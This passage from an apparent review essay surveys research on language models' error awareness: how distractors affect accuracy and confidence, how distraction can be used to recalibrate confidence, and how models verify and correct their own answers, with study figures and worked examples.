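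An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a model judges 100 words from the user, gets 95 right and always states a confidence of 4. It also judges 100 words of its own, gets 70 right and always states a confidence of 5. Most of its errors have the higher confidence, so its AUROC over all 200 judgements is only 0.28, even though its confidence is the same for right and wrong judgements within each group. If its confidence were slightly higher for right judgements within each group, the overall AUROC would still be far below 0.5.

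For someone relying on the model, the overall figure matters more. They are asking because they don't know where a word came from, so they cannot correct for the difference. But as evidence about how the model works, the result is narrower than it first appears. The model had some information about its errors, but its confidence also reflected something else that was misleading. This is still a dissociation, since task performance improved while confidence became a worse guide to which answers were correct. The improvement was modest, and a single run has only ten test questions, so a good run contains very few errors. The result therefore depends on averaging over many runs.

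Feedback did not affect every model like this. In the shorter version, the d′ of Gemma 3 12B fell to −0.95 with feedback, which means that it could evidently still tell its own words from the user's to some extent, but systematically attributed the user's words to itself and its own to the user. Over all six models and both lengths of the task, average confidence in right and wrong judgements differed by only 0.001 on the six-point scale, because two small effects cancelled out. Confidence was 0.06 points higher on right judgements without feedback, and 0.06 points higher on wrong ones with feedback.

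## Resistance to distractors

Irrelevant or misleading material still lowers the accuracy of most language models, including those that reason at length before answering. Their stated confidence often doesn't fall with their accuracy, and in some tests it rises. A tester can still learn a good deal about which answers are wrong by trying to distract the model and seeing which answers change. There is very little direct evidence on whether models can detect that they have been distracted.

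### Three things called distraction

Researchers use the word for three kinds of test, which put different demands on a model.

| Test | Example item | What pulls towards an error |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant material | A long extract from Shakespeare's plays, then an olympiad maths problem | Nothing in particular; the extract only takes up space |
| Habitual response | The word RED with a label giving its colour as blue; name the colour | The habit of reading the word |
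| Wrong options | "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", with Michio Sugeno and three plausible wrong names to choose from | The wrong names |

The Shakespeare suggests no answer to the maths problem, whereas the word RED suggests a specific wrong one. A list of options includes several wrong answers but also the right one, so it can make a question easier. A model that does well on one of these tests may therefore do badly on another.

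### Suppressing a habitual response

The colour-naming item is a text version of the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed colour word. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave it to 54 open models, along with 12 other tasks from psychology, and compared the results with published human data. The models were right 92.6% of the time when the word and the colour agreed, but only 55.5% of the time when they conflicted. People's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. The models' drop was 32 percentage points larger than people's (95% interval 25 to 45). The models answered with the word itself on 37.6% of the conflicting items, which accounts for more than four fifths of their errors on those items.

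The excess was much smaller in the nine models with 27 billion parameters or more. It averaged 4.3 points, and only three of the nine lost more accuracy than people did. The interval runs from −3 to 14 points, so these models might be as resistant as people or considerably less resistant. Across the whole panel, Hou and colleagues found no reliable relation between model size and interference.

Some of the average drop in accuracy on conflicting items may come from models that did the wrong task. A model that always reads out the word gets every matching item right and every conflicting item wrong, which looks like a complete failure to suppress the word. The comparison with humans is also inexact, because people saw real colours and had to respond quickly, while the models read text with no time limit.

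An earlier study, *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025), found an even larger gap on the flanker task, where one must respond to the middle symbol in a row and ignore its neighbours. In the version it used, X and C call for the response A, and B and V call for L. The right response to BBCBB is therefore A, although the four Bs around the C call for L. Six open models from 2024 were almost perfect when all the letters called for the same response and scored about 40–60% when they conflicted. People score 93–96%. The models may simply have had trouble finding the middle letter, which they didn't need to do when all the letters called for the same response.

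CogBattery used arrows instead of letters. Conflict lowered the models' accuracy by 12.5 points and people's by 5.9, a difference that could be due to chance. But only 18 of the 54 models beat chance on the matching rows, and a model that guesses on matching rows has no accuracy to lose on conflicting ones. Among the 18 that beat chance, the drop was 32 points larger than in people.

Accuracy can also miss interference altogether. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, gave familiar words temporary meanings. One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor" under that definition. The right answer is "forest", and the habitual one is "hospital". A control prompt replaces "doctor" with a word that has weak associations, such as "class". Wang then compares the two:

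interference = margin in the control − margin in the conflict

where the margin is log P(forest) − log P(hospital). In Gemma 2 2B the margin was 16.6 in the control and 8.0 in the conflict. The model thus went from finding "forest" about 17 million times as likely as "hospital" to about 3,000 times. It would answer correctly either way, so a test of accuracy would record no distraction at all.

Average interference was positive in all 11 model versions Wang tested, which had 1 to 9 billion parameters. It was larger when the model ordinarily preferred the habitual answer more strongly, except when the new meaning was the opposite of the old one ("small" defined as "big"). Wang also used these opposites to examine internal activity in five of the smaller models. Copying activity from the control run into the conflict run at the defined word, its new meaning and the later question restored nearly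 the whole margin. When the activity for the new meaning came from a different item, the habitual answer still became less likely, but the right answer lost even more support. At least in this case, resisting a habit seems to depend on maintaining support for the right answer as well as suppressing the wrong one.

### Irrelevant text and long reasoning

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering, might be expected to recognise irrelevant text and ignore it. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, tested five of them on 400 olympiad maths problems, with and without Shakespeare in front. (Tokens are the word pieces that a model reads and writes.)

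| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy, after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, alone | Reasoning tokens, after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |

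With distractors, every model became less accurate and reasoned for less time. Resistance also varied between models of similar accuracy. This variation was clearer on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, where Kimi K2 Thinking's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 78.0% and GPT-oss-120B's fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. This is a single dissociation between task accuracy and resistance to distractors.

A model can correctly label material as irrelevant while that material still changes how carefully it works. The models did not seem confused by the Shakespeare. In the Qwen3 32B reasoning that Rodionov and colleagues read, the model briefly mentioned the extract, called it irrelevant and moved on. The largest change was in how much the model checked its answer. It reached its first candidate answer about 12% sooner, but its reasoning after that point was 36% shorter. To test whether the extract itself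 was responsible, the researchers removed the last 64 tokens from finished reasoning and had the model generate them again, with or without Shakespeare in front. The model ended its reasoning within those tokens 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare and 21% of the time without.

Material that resembles the question tends to do more damage. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) ran models on 11 existing tests after adding random documents, unrelated chat histories or misleading text written for each question. The misleading text lowered the average score of Gemini 2.5 Pro by 38% and that of a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, by 81%. These averages are harmonic means, which give great weight to the lowest scores; the ordinary averages fell by about 29% and 45%. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 84% to 33% on one test that requires combining several documents,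 but only from 88% to 83% on competition maths.

Lee and colleagues conclude that a high score without distractors does not guarantee robustness to them. This holds among their four strongest models, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest without distractors but dropped the most when they were added. But the three weakest models all dropped more than those four, so the two abilities are related across the full set.

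In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026), distractors that resembled the real problem lowered accuracy most on analogy questions, where each one suggested another possible rule. They did not lower accuracy on questions about chains of facts, because the names in the question showed which chain to follow.

The evidence conflicts on whether longer reasoning makes distraction worse. Lee and colleagues report that, with distractors present, accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. But models also reason longer on harder questions, so this trend alone cannot show that the extra reasoning causes the errors. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found that, among models that answer questions about images, the reasoning versions mentioned irrelevant cues more often than the base versions and more often treated them as evidence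 for a wrong answer. Reasoning models write more, so some increase in mentions is unsurprising, but their use of irrelevant cues as evidence suggests one way reasoning could amplify a distraction.

Rodionov and colleagues tested this more directly by making models continue their reasoning. They took reasoning that the models had written with Shakespeare text in their context and added an instruction to check everything again. Accuracy on the olympiad problems rose slightly, from 67.0% to 68.3% for Gemma 4 31B and from 67.8% to 68.5% for Qwen3.5 27B. It rose further, to 71.8% and 69.3% respectively, when they also removed the Shakespeare text before the check.

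Length is also only part of the explanation. The same researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on examples that included irrelevant material, so that it would keep reasoning at its usual length. On a set of maths problems, it wrote nearly as much with 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation before the question as without them (2,606 tokens against 2,869), but its accuracy still fell from 96.1% to 89.8%. My best guess is that irrelevant text makes models stop checking early, while a misleading suggestion gives long reasoning something wrong to build on.

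### What distraction does to confidence

Rodionov and colleagues showed Qwen3 32B the same nearly finished solutions to maths problems with and without Shakespeare in front, and asked how confident it was in them. It gave the highest possible confidence more often when the Shakespeare was included, whereas a model that registered the effect of a distractor ought to become less sure of its answer.

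| Where the reasoning came from | Top confidence, problem alone | Top confidence, after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| Written with the problem alone | 62.0% | 90.4% |
| Written after Shakespeare | 41.2% | 85.4% |

The reasoning in each row is identical, so the Shakespeare extract caused the rise. With the problem alone, the model gave top confidence to its undistracted reasoning 21 points more often than to its distracted reasoning. Putting the extract first cut that difference to five points. These figures measure how confident the model was, not how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, so they do not show how much error awareness it lost.

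In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured discrimination using AUROC. They gave two models with 8 billion parameters a question and a passage containing the answer, then added two more passages. When the added passages were irrelevant, average confidence rose and AUROC fell by 8.6% in one model and 15.7% in the other. When they supported a wrong answer, average confidence stayed about the same and AUROC fell by 9.1% and 16.1%. Part of these falls may reflect lower accuracy. But the models' average confidence did not fall, as it should have if they had recognised that the passages conflicted.

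Confidence does respond to distractors in some circumstances. When models received only unhelpful passages in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), their accuracy generally fell and their confidence became more spread out instead of uniformly high. The NOVA experiment always included a passage with the right answer, which gave its models a basis for confidence.

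Token probabilities may also reflect distraction that stated confidence does not. In the flanker experiment of de Langis and colleagues, conflicting letters lowered the probability of the right response even when the model answered correctly. Lee and colleagues report that a model's probabilities spread over more possible outputs as the number of distractors grows. These studies used different models and tasks from those in which stated confidence rose, so the contrast is only suggestive.

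### Why listing wrong options can help

Listing wrong options next to the right answer usually improves both accuracy and calibration. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, asked nine models factual questions from three datasets, first with no options and then with the right answer and three plausible wrong ones. Accuracy rose in all 27 combinations of model and dataset, and ECE fell in 25. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35% to 73% and its ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.04. The two exceptions were on TriviaQA, the easiest dataset, where ECE rose from 0.071 to 0.083 for GPT-4o and from 0.025 to 0.048 for GPT-4 Turbo.

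Chhikara tested the idea from psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. The results don't give that idea much support. The prompt always included the right answer in its list of options, so a model could recognise an answer it couldn't recall, and even blind guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

The ECE figures also suggest that the models' confidence barely fell when they were given answer options. For a model that is overconfident at every level, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy. GPT-4o mini had 8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.75 on SimpleQA without options, which implies an average confidence of about 0.83. With options, it had 47% accuracy and an ECE of 0.32, which implies an average confidence of about 0.79. Its accuracy rose by 39 points while its confidence fell by about four, so nearly all the improvement in ECE came from higher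 accuracy. Chhikara's comparison uses accuracy and ECE, so it does not measure error awareness.

Llama 3.1 8B answered 57 TriviaQA questions correctly without options but incorrectly with them, and 119 correctly with options but incorrectly without them. Some of the 57 may be chance variation between two attempts, but a wrong option probably misled the model on others. Leaving the right answer off the list and allowing "none of these" would test resistance better, since the listed answers could then only mislead the model.

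### Using distraction to find errors

*CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026) uses a language model's susceptibility to distraction to adjust its confidence. The method works on questions with a fixed set of possible answers and has five steps.

1. Ask the question and record the answer and its confidence, p.
2. For each answer that the model did not choose, write a distractor in its favour. This can be an assertion ("Wikipedia claims the answer is ..."), a question ("Do you think the answer could be ...?") or a misleading sentence inserted into the item itself.
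3. Ask the question again once with each distractor, and record the new answers and confidences.
4. Calculate how much the answers and the confidence moved.
5. Multiply p by a factor between 0 and 1 that is lower for less stable answers. The original answer stays the same.

Step 4 uses two quantities. With k distractors,

μ = (1/k) × Σ (confidence in the new answer, if it differs from the original; otherwise 0)

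δ = |p − average confidence with distractors|

and the stability score is

λ = (1 − μ) / (δ + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a model answers "contradiction" with confidence 0.90. With one distractor it keeps the answer at 0.80, and with another it switches to "neutral" at 0.70. Then μ is 0.35, δ is 0.15 and λ is about 4.3. If it had kept its answer both times, at 0.88 and 0.90, μ would be 0, δ would be 0.01 and λ would be about 100. The researchers use 200 questions with known answers to put λ on a scale from 0 to 10 and to fit the curve that converts it into the factor in step 5.

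Jawad and Caragea found that answers that shift under distractors are more often wrong. In the four models they checked, accuracy often exceeded 80–90% for answers with μ of 0.2 or less, and fell sharply as μ rose. Their method cut average expected calibration error from 23% to 7% across seven datasets and six models.

A lower ECE alone would be weak evidence, because a tester with 200 graded answers can relabel a model's confidence to match its accuracy without improving discrimination. AUROC is better evidence because it measures discrimination. Jawad and Caragea report it for one model, Qwen3 8B, and it rose on all four datasets.

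| Dataset | AUROC, original confidence | AUROC, CaliDist |
|---|---|---|
| Inference between scientific sentences | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Commonsense questions | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Topics of Yahoo questions | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Paraphrases on Twitter | 0.54 | 0.64 |

The method worked much less well with verbal confidence in the two commercial models. GPT-4o mini's average ECE went from 0.119 to between 0.109 and 0.122, depending on the style of distractor, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's went from 0.127 to between 0.123 and 0.130. With token probabilities, the same two models' ECE fell to between 0.03 and 0.05.

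One possible reason is a weakness in the formula. Models use few distinct confidence values, so δ will often be exactly zero. Suppose a model states 90% confidence every time but changes its answer after every distractor. Its λ is 0.1/ε, which is very large, so it counts as far more stable than the model in the example above that changed its answer once.

Susceptibility to distraction therefore carries information about error, but the tester obtains it by comparing several separate runs. The model sees one prompt at a time and never learns that its answer changed. Qwen's original confidence had a lower AUROC than its adjusted confidence, so it left out some of the information from the comparison. Susceptibility probably predicts error because distractors overturn answers for which the model had only weak support, and such answers are more often wrong. This would hold even if the model never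 noticed a distractor. The assertions may also measure sycophancy, the tendency to go along with whatever a user suggests.

### How to test whether the abilities separate

Very few studies measure distractor resistance and error awareness in the same models, and the closest ones do not relate the two. Cacioli's battery includes an attention task, but accurate models made too few errors on it to assess their error awareness. CogBattery measured Stroop interference and, on separate general-knowledge questions, how well verbal confidence separated right from wrong answers, where the models' average AUROC was 0.57, against 0.71 for people. Hou and colleagues do not report whether the two measures correlate. A simple correlation would be hard to interpret because the largest models were closer to people on both measures, so size alone could produce one.

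*AwarenessBench* includes a task that comes closer to testing whether a model knows what influenced it. Li and colleagues mixed needed and irrelevant conditions in each problem, and asked models to solve it and list exactly the conditions they had used. The score rises with the number of needed conditions listed and falls with the number of irrelevant ones. A model that lists all four needed conditions and one irrelevant one scores 0.89 out of 1. But the score covers only problems the model got right, so it leaves out cases where a distractor led the model to a wrong answer. Models with higher overall awareness scores tended to do worse on this task.

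A direct test would give each model the same questions in three forms: alone, with neutral text, and with text of the same length that favours a wrong answer. Comparing the last two would separate the effect of the wrong answer from that of length. After each answer, the model would state its confidence and choose whether to keep or withdraw the answer, and the tester would record the token probability. The labels for keeping and withdrawing should swap places between questions. In a CogBattery task where models could bet high or low on their answers, 37 of the 54 models always made the same bet, mostly because they were biased towards one label.

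The relevant questions are those that a model answers correctly with neutral text. With misleading text, it will still answer some correctly ("resisted") and get others wrong ("captured"). The captured questions may have been harder for the model all along, so higher confidence on the resisted ones would not be enough to show that it notices distraction. The tester should therefore calculate the AUROC between the two groups twice, first using the model's confidence with neutral text and then its confidence with misleading text. If the AUROC rose from 0.65 with neutral text to 0.85 with misleading text, the model's confidence would reflect something about the distraction itself. If both figures were 0.65, it would reflect only how firmly the model held the answer beforehand. A fall to 0.5 would mean that the misleading text had removed even that information.

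Each form should have two possible answers, so that the tester can use meta-d′ to adjust for differences in accuracy. It should also be hard enough that each model makes at least a hundred errors. Repeating every question several times would show how many answers change by chance.

Comparing models would then show whether those that resist distractors better also judge their answers better, after controlling for accuracy and size. This comparison needs many models. Even with 54 unrelated models, an observed correlation of zero would have a 95% interval of about −0.27 to 0.27, and models from the same family are related. Changing one ability within a single model would be more convincing. For example, marking the irrelevant text as irrelevant might reduce the accuracy lost to distractors without changing metacognitive efficiency. A second change that improved metacognitive efficiency without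 changing the accuracy lost to distractors would complete a double dissociation.

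## How a model checks an answer it has already given

A check can catch an error only if it uses information that wasn't used to produce the answer; otherwise, the model will reach the same conclusion again. Experiments at Google DeepMind suggest that language models evaluate a finished answer in a partly separate way, and that this evaluation contains more information about their errors than they report. But the models make limited use of this information. When the researchers asked Gemma 3 27B to verify its own answers, it endorsed 68% of the wrong ones.

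### Why one signal is not enough

The difficulty is clearest in a task with two possible answers. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, consider a person who judges whether something is moving left or right. The person receives noisy evidence X, centred on −1 for leftward movement and +1 for rightward movement, and answers "right" whenever X is above zero. In the first-order account, confidence comes from the same X. If the two directions are equally likely and the noise has standard deviation σ, Bayes' rule gives

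confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|X| / σ²))

Suppose the movement is to the left, but noise pushes X up to +0.3. With σ = 1, the person wrongly answers "right" with a confidence of 65%. Confidence can't fall below 50%, its value when X is zero, because evidence that favoured "left" would also have changed the answer.

First-order confidence can rank answers, but it never shows that an answer is probably wrong. People often conclude that an answer they gave is probably wrong, and in simple laboratory tasks they notice their slips almost immediately.

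For a language model, the equivalent of X is token probability. A model that always writes the most likely next word has, by this measure, picked the best answer it could. The argument is weaker for open questions than for two-way choices. If the most likely answer to a trivia question has a probability of 30%, a first-order model could correctly judge that answer to be probably wrong, even though it has no better one. So a model that sometimes rejects its own answers does not necessarily have a second signal. A better test is whether its judgments reflect information that token probability does not contain.

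### Judging the finished answer

In the second-order account, a person chooses an answer using one noisy sample of evidence and judges that answer using a second sample, partly correlated with the first. If the second sample points clearly to "left" after the person has answered "right", their confidence drops below 50% and they have detected an error. Detection works best when the second sample is precise and only loosely correlated with the first. If the two samples are identical, the account reduces to the first-order one.

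Fleming and Daw compare checking one's own answer to judging someone else's performance, where the judge sees the answer but not the evidence behind it. The answer then counts as evidence. In one of their simulations, an observer whose second sample of evidence favors neither answer is still about 70% confident, because it takes into account that its answers are usually right.

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) apply the account to language models by comparing it with recall and recognition. A person who is asked for the capital of Australia may come up with Sydney and then, on hearing the word, recognise that it is wrong. When a model produces an answer, the process resembles recall, because the question activates a stored association. The token probability reflects how strong that association is, and a false association can be strong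 too. Checking resembles recognition, because the model processes the question and the complete answer together and can detect how well they fit.

Answering and checking can be separate abilities because a language model reads from left to right, and the computation at each token can use only the text up to that point. The model can therefore assess its complete answer only after writing it. Still, the same network does both jobs with the same stored knowledge, so experiments are needed to show how separate they are in practice.

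### The verification experiment

Kumaran and colleagues took each model through four steps.

1. The model answers a question in a few words, without reasoning, and always writes the likeliest next word.
2. It chooses one of ten confidence phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
3. In a new prompt, it sees the question and its answer and replies "Y" or "N" to whether the answer is correct.
4. It sees the question, its answer and its verdict, and says what it now believes the correct answer to be.

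If a model samples its words at random, a second attempt may succeed only because it is another draw. Having the model always write the most likely word removes this source of false success.

The main test used Gemma 3 27B and 7,227 questions from TriviaQA. The model got 75.5% right at first and 79.2% on the second attempt. When it checked its answers between attempts, it confirmed 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones, a gap of about 30 percentage points. It distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well (d′ = 1.67) but had a strong bias towards saying "yes" (criterion c = −1.34).

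The bias hides a good deal of what the model could detect. With the same d′ and no bias, it would reject about 80% of its wrong answers, at the cost of rejecting about 20% of its right ones. Some leaning towards "yes" is sensible when three quarters of the answers are right. But a respondent that wanted as many correct verdicts as possible would have a criterion of about −0.67, half as extreme as Gemma's. It would reject about 57% of the wrong answers and only 7% of the right ones. (These figures are approximate, since d′ does not strictly suit judgements of one's own answers.)

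Gemma lost its bias toward "yes" on some items when the researchers repeated the experiment with MNLI, a test in which the model labels the relation between two sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. On the neutral items, it confirmed only 55% of its right labels and 34% of its wrong ones, but its d′ was also much lower, at 0.53. Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from Alibaba, came between the two on TriviaQA, confirming 95% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones.

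### What the model registers just after its answer

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), examined whether a model works out its confidence only when asked, or does so as soon as its answer ends and stores the result. The researchers put a line break after the answer and asked for a confidence rating later in the prompt.

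The evidence favours storage. A model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each token in each layer. When researchers shifted Gemma 3 27B's activations at the line break in a "high confidence" direction, the model later stated higher confidence, and shifting them the opposite way lowered it. This worked best in layers 21–25 of the model's 62. The same shift at the colon just before the rating worked best in layers 30–35, as one would expect if the information moves from the line break to the colon. When the researchers copied the line-break activations from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating, stated confidence fell, although the question and the answer were unchanged.

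In the verification study, the researchers read the activations at the same line break and trained a linear probe on them, which is a weighted sum of the activations that predicts some outcome. They tested the probe on questions left out of its training. The request to verify comes after the line break, and the model cannot look ahead, so the activations there cannot depend on the request. The table gives AUROCs for predicting each outcome with the probe at layer 30 and with the best combination of other signals, such as token probability, verbal confidence and the strength of the verdict.

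| Outcome to predict | Cases | Other signals combined | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, all answers | 7,223 | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| Verdict, wrong answers only | 1,764 | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether the model changes a wrong answer | 1,764 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether a changed wrong answer becomes right | 856 | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The second row is the main evidence against a purely first-order account. Token probability hardly predicted which wrong answers the model would reject (AUROC 0.53). Verbal confidence predicted this better (0.70), and the probe did much better than either.

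The 0.958 measures how well the probe predicts the model's verdict, and every answer in that row is wrong. The figure therefore shows that the model's verdict is more or less settled before anyone asks for it. It does not show that the activations reveal errors the model fails to report. The researchers did not train any probe to predict whether the first answer was right.

In the same study, the probe's score correlated 0.46 with whether the first answer was right, which corresponds to an AUROC of very roughly 0.8. Verbal confidence had an AUROC of 0.74, and the yes-or-no verdict, treated as a confidence scale with two values, had an AUROC of only 0.65. The model therefore seems to contain more information about its errors than its answers convey, but the advantage over its stated confidence is modest. The most information is lost when the model must give a one-word verdict, which is nearly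 always "yes".

Gemma's later behaviour also suggests that it can be uncertain about an answer it endorses. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected, but also 27% of those it had endorsed. The probe predicted which endorsed errors Gemma would change with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.56 for the other signals.

The last row of the table covers the 856 wrong answers that the model changed. About a third of the changes produced a right answer, whether the model had said "yes" or "no" to the original. Neither verbal confidence nor the strength of the verdict predicted which changes would succeed. The probe did so weakly, with an AUROC of 0.614. With this many cases, the 95% interval is about 0.57 to 0.66, so the result is probably not due to chance. But a simple model that used only the wording and length of the question and answer reached 0.585 when predicting whether the second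 answer would be right. Kumaran and colleagues describe 0.585 as near chance, and by the same standard the probe's score is not far above chance.

The replications gave higher figures. For Qwen, the probe predicted successful changes with an AUROC of 0.68, against 0.58 for the other signals. For Gemma on the neutral MNLI items, it reached 0.86, while the other signals were at chance. But a model that changes its label on MNLI has only two others to choose from, which probably makes success easier to predict than on trivia. A probe trained to predict successful changes on one task was close to chance on the other. If models have a signal for whether they could correct an answer, it does not take the same form in both tasks.

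### Whether the signal produces the verdict

A probe can find information that a model never uses, so the researchers tested whether Gemma uses the information at the line break. They replaced the answer in the verification prompt with an average of other answers. On 1,000 questions, d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09, so the model could no longer tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They then restored the original activations at one token and one layer at a time.

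| Token restored | Layer | Share of lost d′ recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the answer | 15 | about 100% |
| Line break after the answer | 30 | about 74% |
| Last token of the prompt | 35 | about 107% |

Restoring the token after the line break recovered nothing, although a probe could read the verdict there too. The recovery at the line break therefore cannot be explained by readable information alone.

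The line break is not essential, however. When the researchers erased only its activations, d′ hardly changed. Erasing the last token of the answer lowered d′ far more. At layer 27, d′ fell to 0.82 when they erased that token alone and to 0.31 when they erased both, so the two tokens apparently carry overlapping copies of the evaluation. This result is harder to interpret, because erasing the last answer token removes part of the answer along with any evaluation of it.

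Qwen showed the same general pattern, but its d′ fell only from 1.44 to 0.83 when the researchers replaced its answer with an average. Without the answer, Qwen kept more than half of its ability to spot errors, probably because the question alone partly indicates how likely the model is to get it wrong. That part of its ability cannot come from judging how well the answer fits.

The study covers two modest-sized models that gave answers of a few words without reasoning first. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may use the same signal to decide when to backtrack, but did not test this.

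### Noticing an error and fixing it

Early studies disagreed about whether a model can improve an answer by reviewing it. The 2023 paper "Self-Refine" reported gains from having a model criticise and rewrite its own output. Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that models could not reliably correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes made their answers worse. Other studies found that asking a model whether it was sure lowered its accuracy.

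These results are easier to reconcile if one separates the two effects of a review:

change in accuracy = share of questions corrected − share of questions spoiled

Gemma's bias towards "yes" meant that it changed few right answers on TriviaQA, so correcting about a third of its 856 wrong answers was enough to raise its accuracy by 3.7 points. A prompt that implies the answer is wrong could make a model correct more errors but still lower its accuracy, because the model could also change more right answers.

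Noticing an error and correcting it are also different abilities. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three older models 500 grade-school maths problems and examined only their wrong solutions. Each model judged whether its solution was correct and, in a separate test, tried to correct it.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors | Errors noticed | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 57% | 17% |
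| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 82% | 27% |

Claude 3 Haiku detected far fewer errors than GPT-3.5 Turbo but corrected about as many, because redoing a problem sometimes gives the right answer even if the model found nothing wrong with its first attempt. Similarly, Gemma changed trivia answers that it had just judged correct.

GPT-3.5 Turbo may have noticed more errors mostly because it was more inclined to say "incorrect". All the solutions in this test were wrong, so we would also need to know how often each model rejected its correct solutions to tell whether GPT-3.5 Turbo was better at finding errors.

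Li also proposes that stronger models correct a smaller share of their errors because the few they make are deeper, such as misreading the problem rather than making an arithmetic slip. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. DeepSeek-Chat corrected five of its 30 errors, with a 95% interval of 6–35%, which includes the rates of the other two models. The models also classified their own errors, and those classifications may be inaccurate.

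### Whether models go easier on their own errors

Gemma was much better at rejecting wrong answers it had not produced. For 1,929 of the trivia questions, Kumaran and colleagues had GPT-4o write three other wrong answers. Gemma endorsed 59% of its own wrong answers to these questions, but only 31% of the plausible alternatives, 11% of the clearly wrong ones and 2% of the unrelated ones.

This does not show that Gemma favours answers because it wrote them. A model's own wrong answer is the one it rated highest, so the model is likely to find it more convincing than a wrong answer from elsewhere. A model might accept its own errors too readily because it still lacks the knowledge it needed to avoid them, or because it treats its own text differently, and these two explanations call for different remedies.

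There is good evidence that a model checking its own answer shares the ignorance that produced the error. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. They estimated how much accuracy would improve if solutions were sampled until a checking model accepted one. The gain was smallest when models checked their own solutions and generally largest when they checked those of another model family. Models that were better at solving problems tended to accept a larger share of wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, but a slightly smaller share from other families.

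Some of this may be because strong models already catch the easy errors while writing their solutions. Lu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek-R1 models, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. A Qwen3 model has therefore usually checked its solution once already, and a second check by the same model is less likely to find any error that remains.

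In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six open models questions about medical images, then had each model judge wrong answers from all six without telling it which model had produced them. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors than those of the others, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for a model's own errors. At those odds, a model that accepted 60% of comparable errors from others would accept between 78% and 93% of its own.

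Since the prompt did not say who wrote the answer, shared ignorance is the most likely explanation, although a model might in principle recognise its own style. When the researchers asked the models to answer the questions again without seeing the earlier wrong answer, 79% of the new answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it, which also supports this explanation. With the verdicts as feedback, the models corrected only 1.5–5.9% of their initial errors after five rounds of answering and checking, depending on the dataset.

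Making the check a different task did help. Jin and colleagues first had the model produce a rival answer and turn the disagreement into a question about a visible detail. The model then answered that question from the image, without seeing either answer. This overturned 24% of the wrong answers that the models had accepted, but also 12% of the right ones, so the check is still fairly crude. The result agrees with the second-order account, in which a check finds more errors when its evidence is less correlated with the evidence behind the answer.

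To test the other explanation, one has to hold the error constant and change only whose it appears to be. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, did this by putting the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, from which the model then continued. For example, the text might state that 1 + 1 is 3. Tsui calls the difference in how often models reach the right answer a blind spot:

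blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when a mistake is in its own reply rather than in the user's message. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the mistake is the user's, but 28% of the time when it is the model's own, has a blind spot of 65%. The average over 14 open models that do not reason at length was 64.5%. Lack of knowledge cannot explain this drop, because the models could correct the same errors when they came from the user.

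The figure is weak evidence of how often models overlook their real errors, though, because most of the inserted mistakes were ones the models might never have made. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8%. The models could have caught those errors in their own replies, but for the rest, the test cannot show whether they lacked the knowledge or failed to use it. The two conditions also differ in more than authorship, since a model is expected to respond to a user's message but has to interrupt itself to correct a reply in progress. Tsui therefore limits the claim to the role a text has in the conversation.

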